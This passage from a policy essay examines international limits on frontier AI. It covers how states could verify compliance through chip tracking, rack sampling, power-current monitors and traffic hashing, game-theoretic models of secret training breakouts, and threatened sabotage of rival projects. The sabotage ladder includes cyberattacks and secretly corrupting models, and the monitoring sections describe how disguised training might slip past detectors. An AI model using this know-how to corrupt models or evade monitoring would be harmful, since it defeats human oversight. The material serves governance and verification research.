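Any limit would lose some of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that existing models and specialised tools would remain available, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs the loss. The second argument depends on how likely extinction is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, so most gave a lower figure.

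Plan A's supporters answer that their slowdown would hardly feel like one. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Those numbers are assumptions about what expert-level AI could do, and many voters might see the loss of paid work as a drawback.

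Limits can also entrench today's leaders. In the MIRI draft, other countries may suggest amendments but have no vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend a small Council on the grounds that it can adapt quickly and admit new members later. This is unlikely to satisfy India, because both founders would have to agree to each new member. Plan A addresses this better because it spreads computing power and robot production to other countries.

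The governing body could become dangerous because it would know where the chips are and who works on what. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this information, but think an unrestrained race is worse because it might let one to ten people control superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. The vetoes in their draft protect the United States and China, but do little for a researcher whose government abuses the rules. American courts might offer such a researcher more protection. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government could keep such privately produced information secret. A ban on publishing AI research would probably raise that question again.

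Definitions also go out of date. The MIRI draft defines AI so broadly that it might cover a spellchecker, as Scher and colleagues admit, but a narrower definition might miss a new method that needs few chips. They leave the details to annexes that the Technical Body can update, which works for routine changes. But a change that would hurt one great power more than the other could still be vetoed, so negotiators would do better to settle the most likely cases before signing, while each side still wants something from the other.

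## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government that restrains its own developers will want evidence that its rival is doing the same. No government can yet verify compliance with most limits on frontier AI. Some of the equipment exists and more is in development. The harder problem is that access good enough to reassure a rival could also let it steal a model or choose a target to attack.

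### Why states refuse to be watched

Two rivals could in principle save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on the balance of arms it would produce, but they very rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The talks in the earlier example of data-centre inspectors failed for this reason, since American senators insisted on more access than China's leadership would allow.

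Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme case. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him (Harack, Trager et al., *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). His fear was reasonable, since press reports in 1999 said that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

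Harack and colleagues think the severity of the problem depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and how much the rival's spies already know. An ideal check would reveal only whether a party is complying.

Frontier AI has several kinds of secret, and they need different protection. An inspector could carry away a whole model, because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. An improvement to a training algorithm may be a short idea that a visiting expert could remember. The address of a military data centre may itself be secret, because an enemy could bomb the building. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors would check the contents and attach monitoring devices, and the armed forces would then move the containers to places they need not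 disclose.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) expect agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses to be hardest where inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart and where the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI closely fits both conditions.

### Nuclear inspections, and a treaty without any

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking a dual-use technology. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors audit the records, measure samples, attach seals and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, which is roughly enough for one bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. They try to do so within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within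 a year if it would need long processing first.

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared material. In Iraq they found the accounts in order while the government was secretly trying to enrich uranium. The agency then began to make more use of satellite images, dust samples and published research. In 1992, its samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea still built a bomb, but other governments had years of warning. In 1997, the agency's board approved a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

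The IAEA's record is less useful as a precedent for inspecting the United States and China, which, like the other three recognised nuclear powers, admit its inspectors only to civilian facilities they choose to offer. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer precedents. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. They could check large containers leaving the factories but had no right to roam the workshops. Such access can end suddenly. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine.

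The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Harack and colleagues say this is because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and because effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. The Soviet Union was already violating the treaty in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Other members were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect confidential business information.

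Large training runs need a scarce physical input that inspectors can count, much as they count nuclear material. But small groups can do AI research with ordinary-looking equipment, as they can in biology.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared uses of chips and checks for undeclared uses. In practice, inspectors have to know where the chips are before they can do either.

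*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres contain AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it through the suppliers' records to a registered owner. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central list. Governments would have to declare them, and inspectors would visit and compare serial numbers.

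Cameras and guarded gates could then show whether chips had moved between visits. Chips could also report their approximate location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This avoids a visit and need not reveal an exact address. But each chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

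They rated 37 such building blocks for technical feasibility and estimated how long each would take to prepare:

| Instrument | What it can establish | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Who should have which chips | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Whether declared chips are present | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New buildings and power supplies | Under 1 year |
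| Joint monitoring of gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years |
| Location from signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | 2 to 4 years |
| Seals and tamper-evident casings | Whether someone has opened the hardware | 1 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart rate all six instruments as highly feasible, but their ratings don't measure whether a government would allow them. The most intrusive instruments are among the quickest to prepare, so a government in a hurry would have to admit more foreigners than one that had invested earlier in better equipment.

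### How many racks to open

Inspectors cannot open every machine on a large site, so they have to choose a random sample. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and that 10 of them no longer match the declaration. The chance that the first rack an inspector opens is in order is 990/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 989/999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing every altered rack, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one:

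| Racks opened, out of 1,000 | 1 altered | 10 altered | 50 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 altered racks, inspectors would need to open 258. The chance of finding one depends mostly on how many racks they open and what share have been altered, and the size of the site makes little difference. If the site had 10,000 racks and 100 altered ones, opening 100 would still give a 64% chance. A single altered rack is very hard to find by sampling.

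These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered rack when they open one. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, opening 100 racks gives about a 57% chance of finding one, instead of 65%. With perfect recognition, four visits, each with a new random sample of 100, raise the chance from 65% to about 99% if the alterations stay in place.

The sample size should depend on how many altered racks would matter, as with the IAEA's significant quantity. A rack might hold 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 10 racks would hold 320. At the speed implied by the MIRI draft's figures, 320 chips could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks. Inspectors who visit quarterly might discover such a run only after it had finished. For a 95% chance of detection with monthly visits, they would have to open a quarter of the site's racks every month, which few operators would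 tolerate. Seals and cameras that work between visits look like a better option.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

A chip at its declared location may still be used for forbidden work. Most AI chips can both train and run models, and an agreement would usually limit only training. One way to check is to account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and both sides work out whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a violation.

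The 32,000 H100s at the site above provide about 23 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.2% of the total. To rule out one such run a month, the operator would therefore have to account for almost 99% of the chip-hours. Inspectors can accept a smaller percentage error at a larger site, because the same run would take a smaller share of its chip-hours.

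Inspectors could confirm part of the log by rerunning some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. This requires the operator to hand over code and data, so governments would like methods that need neither. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would carry text answers to customers but not the enormous flow of numbers between chips in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and leave a camera, without seeing any code. But a limit that strict might also prevent permitted work with images and video, and changes in how developers train models could make it less effective.

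A more flexible method would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone forces it open. The processor could compare the chip's activity with the log. Scher and Thiergart think engineers might develop it in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in another year. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the design.

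#### Reading the power supply

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws is enough to show what it is doing. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip.

1. A coil around the power cable measured the current, with no access to the chip's software.
2. Kimpson recorded the permitted work: idling, reading users' prompts and writing answers.
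3. Software divided the recordings into windows of five seconds, described each by 25 features of the current's pattern, and learned what permitted windows look like.
4. It set a threshold that only 5% of a separate set of permitted windows exceeded.
5. When at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, it raised an alarm.

The last rule is meant to reduce false alarms. If the windows were independent, a 5% chance of error in each would mean only a 0.12% chance of error in three or more out of five. The windows overlap, so the real improvement is smaller.

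The software was given no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained any, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier studies had instead used examples to teach software to recognise training. Their software was 97% and 98% accurate, but did much worse on some disguises that were not in the examples.

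The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. For a working chip, the test can only rule out rates above about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. A usable system would have to combine readings from many chips or require stronger evidence before alerting an inspector. The model also had only 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

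Kimpson's method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When the software used recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of ordinary answering on other days, so inspectors would need recordings from several sessions. Some flaws in the recordings cause constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but others cause the monitor to miss activity it should flag. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know is forbidden. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Inspectors would still have to find out what, much as the IAEA does when a nuclear operator's figures are inconsistent.

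#### Recording everything that goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would calculate hashes of all the traffic on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data, but nobody can practically work out the data from it. The inspecting government would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the traffic.

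Inspectors could later pick a hash and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the data produced a different hash, that would show that the operator's record was false. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

The design tries to avoid any processor that both governments would have to trust. Each side supplies some of the parts, and glass splitters give the other side a copy of the light passing through the fibre. This lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and lets the inspectors confirm that nobody has changed the hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, each government commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device also rewrites the routine technical parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed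 schedule, so that neither those parts nor the timing can carry hidden information.

Cankaya and colleagues think the device could serve sites with more than 100,000 chips, and that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Nobody has built one yet. It could not catch every hidden message, and it would be useless if the site had another connection to the outside, so inspectors would still have to watch the building. It would not directly detect forbidden work inside, but it would make the results difficult to take out in secret.

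### Checking that the declared work is allowed

Once inspectors know what a developer ran, they have to judge whether the rules allowed it. If the rule is a limit on FLOP, this is simple arithmetic. If the rule concerns what a model can do, somebody has to test the model, and its owner will not want to hand it to a rival.

Harack and colleagues would carry out such tests in a neutral data centre that the governments build and guard together:

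1. While the developer trains or runs a model, trusted hardware records hashes of its code, data and weights.
2. The developer later sends the originals to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there check them against the hashes, which would expose an attempt to substitute a different model.
4. They run the tests, including some that the inspecting government keeps secret so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
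5. Both governments learn the results but see neither the model nor the secret tests.

The hashes could come from "confidential computing", a set of security features built into some leading AI chips, or from separate devices on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, since a flaw in one would probably not affect the other. They offer less guidance on where to put the data centre. The government that controlled the site could seize the machines if the agreement collapsed, and both governments might worry about seizure in a third country too.

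Secure computers would not improve the tests themselves. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Even a perfectly secret test would give both governments false confidence if it missed a dangerous ability.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the risk of inspecting only the sites a government declares. Satellites can show a new building, but seldom whether it is an AI data centre or an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret sites might work if only very large ones mattered, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rely mostly on tracking chips, since any chip that inspectors can account for is unavailable to a secret project. A country could try to make its own chips in secret, but tracking chipmaking machines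 might prevent that for years.

People are the other main source of information. Intelligence agencies can recruit them or intercept their messages, and inspectors can interview them. Some may come forward on their own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might also need to promise asylum to informants and their families.

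Informants are more likely to expose large projects. If each of 500 people has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. Governments choose loyal staff for secret work and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower. A Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by reporting than an American one, so Beijing might learn more than Washington from the same whistleblower programme.

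### Where the three main reports differ

Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues all conclude that governments could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI development. The three groups are not fully independent, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Most of Baker's group work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The conclusions rest on expert judgement, including 18 interviews by Baker and colleagues, rather than on trials of a complete system.

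The reports also ask different questions. Scher and Thiergart start with the instruments. Harack and colleagues start with five families of agreement and ask which of them a government could check:

| Family | Example | Checkable now | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing findings about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
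| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates for data centres are more impressive than they look, because they are based on the assumptions that developers can train across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that the rules cover even secret military work. An agreement limited to large civilian sites should be easier to check. The table's entries for weapons are discouraging, because weapons move around and no armed force wants to let a rival inspect them.

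Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and describe six layers of verification. One is the security features in the chips. Two use outside devices, one to copy the traffic between chips and the other to measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that the layers are largely independent and that any one of them, if complete, could verify compliance by itself.

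The value of having six layers depends on their independence. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, six independent layers would together have a 98% chance. But whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all depend on an insider who is willing to talk or careless enough to leak. If those three succeeded or failed together, the six layers would work like four, and the chance would fall to 94%. The difference would matter less if each layer were more likely to detect a violation.

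The reports disagree most about what to build first. Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution to the problems with adding new mechanisms to AI chips, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices, which engineers might be able to develop in months. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but admit the security problems are severe. They expect that the verification layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on those alone.

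For an agreement in the next year or two, governments would have a fairly narrow choice of methods. They could use inspectors, cameras, limits on connections, intelligence and whistleblowers, and accept that these reveal more than they would like. Kimpson's experiment and the design by Cankaya and colleagues make separate devices look more practical than they did in 2025, but a bench test of one chip is still far from a national system. Most of the money for further development would be spent before any agreement existed, and either government could pay for trials on its own territory without the other's help.

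### Why research is harder to check

Inspectors would find the MIRI draft's limits on research much harder to check than its limits on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, but Scher relays an estimate that about half the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Inspectors would also have to judge from the ideas themselves whether research was forbidden.

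Enforcing a ban on frontier AI research would be difficult, but several things would help. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Scher thinks that tens of thousands of people, perhaps fewer, have the skills to advance the frontier, and that most would stop if the work became a crime. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

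His catalogue has 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what users ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Tighter security for algorithms and data |

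Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One, for example, has leaders declare that nobody may take part in secret work, even under orders. Others have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automatic review of code and requests to work best in declared organisations.

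One of the more promising ideas is for inspectors to examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but if inspectors watched all the large clusters, the group would have trouble using the algorithm on one of them unnoticed. Checking research would then partly become a matter of checking large-scale computing, which governments have a better chance of doing. This would not help against a secret cluster large enough to use the algorithm.

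Checks on research also intrude much further into people's lives than checks on chips do. Those Scher lists include sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on work computers and review of papers before publication. He warns that a government could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A democracy might reject some of them for that reason even if its rival accepted them all, leaving the two sides with unequal confidence in each other's compliance.

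A limit on AI research would be easier to check if governments agreed on it while the research still depends on human experts. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who could reveal it as whistleblowers or in interviews. If AI systems come to do most of the research, as the leading developers intend, a project could manage with chips and very few people, and whistleblowers and interviews would become much less useful.

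## Deterring a secret breach and answering one

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile. The United States complained for five years but never found a response that changed Russia's mind. The American strategist Fred Iklé had described this problem in *After Detection – What?* (1961), where he argued that a government tempted to cheat cares less about whether it will be caught than about what the other side will do next.

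Detecting a secret training run will therefore deter a breach only if the other government can respond before the advantage becomes decisive and would rather respond than let the breach go.

### One breach and the time to answer it

Suppose that the United States and China stop training new models on 1 January, with China six months behind. On 1 March a Chinese project secretly resumes training, a breach known as a breakout. The project would need 12 months to pass the best American model. American developers would need two months to restart, so Washington has a response window of ten months. If inspectors find the project in November, the United States can restart while it is still ahead. If they find it the following February, the United States will not have enough time to restart before it loses its lead.

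The economist Li Gan has modelled how long such a window lasts and when it is long enough for both countries to keep an agreement. A follower in this model advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. If *a* is its own monthly progress, *G* the gap in capability and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

follower's monthly progress = *a* + δ*G*

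When the leader halts, the gap narrows and there is less left to learn from the leader. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up in

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

If a follower is six months behind, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research, then *T* is ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. The leader can therefore stop for about twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

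In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up because its computing power grows and better AI models help with it. Gan chose the remaining numbers so that a follower six months behind still needs 12 months to catch up. With those numbers, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share, which follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project.

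During a pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles every year. A project that breaks out later therefore starts with more chips and catches up sooner:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that deters a breach (average time to find one) | Worth its cost to both countries? |
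|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

A rule requiring inspectors to find any breach within ten months would be adequate at first but useless a year later. The visible gap would not have changed, so a government that watched only that gap would miss the danger.

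### When both countries prefer to comply

The last two columns come from a game between the two countries. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which they share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The results are:

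- **Both pause:** each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **One advances and the other does not respond:** the first gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- **Both advance:** each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country can restart, which leaves both with 1.0. Its threat to restart is credible because it would get only 0.6 by waiting.

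Let *m* be the average number of findings a month while a breach is under way, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a breach goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A breakout is then not worth trying if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter a breach.

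Each country will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Cooperation gains each of them 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and monitoring subtracts 27*m* from that, so neither will accept *m* above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors would find a breach in 18 months on average. Monitoring can deter a breach and still be acceptable to both countries only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Plan A's pause would last five years, but if restarting takes no time, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter a breach would take more from each country than it gains by cooperating.

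Monitoring in this game needs to catch only 32% of breakouts in time to deter a breach, because complying is worth 2.5 to a country, fairly close to the 3.2 from a successful breakout. Few presidents would accept a system that misses two in three secret projects. To catch nine in ten, inspectors would have to find a breach in 5.2 months on average even at the start, and neither country in the example would pay for detection faster than 18 months. Satisfying both conditions also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since each country would still race if it expected the other to.

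### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 12.0 months | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 months | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 months | 13.79 months | It cannot start |
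| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 months | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress | 7.6 months | 6.89 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | 4.4 months | 6.89 months | It cannot start |

The pause in Gan's game lasts 36 months. At month 31.8, the time left becomes too short for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The game stops applying at that point, but this does not mean the agreement fails.

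Matched safety research makes cooperation more attractive. Gan estimates that if both countries verifiably do as much safety research as the leader would, the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, enough to add more than six months.

The bottom two rows matter most for the choice of terms. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. A follower with the leader's compute needs 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day, and an agreement with it could begin only if monitoring became much cheaper. Offering China chips in return for accepting limits would make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would also shorten the time Washington has to respond to a breach. A negotiator who offers chips should ask for better monitoring in exchange.

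Catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. A limit on new chips would make catch-up time shrink more slowly, and a freeze would stop it from shrinking, but a freeze would also hold back ordinary uses of AI.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and keeps all the payoffs fixed as the pause goes on. Gan also assumes that China would have 12 months to respond if the United States cheated. If that window shrank as American computing power grew, the agreement might hold only until month 12.4. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, so it leaves out the danger that openness helps a rival to attack, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If that danger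 raised the cost of monitoring by about 75%, no agreement could start.

The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. Yet in Gan's calculation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the top of the model's scale first, in month 39.6, because it has much more compute. A government that cared only about who reaches the top first would have less reason to fear a secret project.

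In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a full-speed race by both countries carries about an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the figure used in the game. At that level, the leading country would rather fall behind than resume racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. People who think a race would probably end in disaster therefore have the most reason to look for another response to a breach.

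### Threatening to sabotage the project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a great power tried to build AI that could make it overwhelmingly powerful, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage that begins with cyberattacks and secretly corrupting models, and ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

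Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, conclude that sabotage can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They consider frontier projects easy targets because the data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, security at most developers is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

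Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. A delay could still help against an AI breakout. If the other country has seven months to respond and needs nine, sabotage that delays the breakout by two months would be enough.

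Critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, and that states threatened with sabotage would have a strong reason to accept inspections. Their answer is plausible, but it means the scheme would be least reliable in its early years, before the inspections existed. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on both sides having enough visibility into each other's progress and enough ability to sabotage it.

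Another question is what would justify an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line and that AI development has no equivalent. MIRI raises the same problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and doubts that sabotage could reliably hold a project back. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI research done entirely by AI systems. They add that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals, for example, have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how devastating it would have to be.

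Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is clear in principle, but AI systems are likely to take over research gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when human researchers were no longer needed. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better inspections would allow an earlier red line, leaving more time to respond.

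Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try, since the sabotage could fail. This seems the hardest objection to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage would at least push a determined rival towards less provocative methods and make it spend money on protection, which would slow it down. These benefits are real but much smaller than preventing the project. The threat would deter more if sabotage also brought penalties that a state could avoid by stopping voluntarily.

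Another risk is war. Rehman and his colleagues fear that a government might attack too early on bad intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states can protect their projects against hacking, which would leave only physical attacks as a threat, and they consider that situation unstable. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, but they warn that a state that feared a first strike, even mistakenly, might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

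Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence would create these tensions anyway, and that an agreed ladder of escalation would make them less dangerous. They are right that governments may consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. But their proposal asks states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals would see this as a drastic escalation, and a data centre that is open to a foreign government's hackers is probably open to criminals too.

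Sabotage makes more sense as the last step in enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. The agreement would define the red line and provide the inspectors, and a state that stopped when challenged would keep the benefits of membership. The MIRI draft provides for force in this way.

### Milder responses

Most breaches would not justify an attack, and some alarms will be false. A negotiator can choose from several responses:

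| Response | How soon it could work | Effect on a secret project | Cost to the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding an explanation and a special inspection | Days to weeks | None, unless the other side gives in | Very little |
| Suspending benefits of membership | About a month, if automatic | Makes it less rewarding | Lost sales and cooperation |
| Sanctions and chip bans | Months to years | Slows the supply of money and new chips | Lost trade and retaliation |
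| Resuming development | As long as a restart takes | None, but protects the responder's position | The end of the pause and more risk for everyone |
| Sabotage | Hours or days, after long preparation | Delays it | Possible war |

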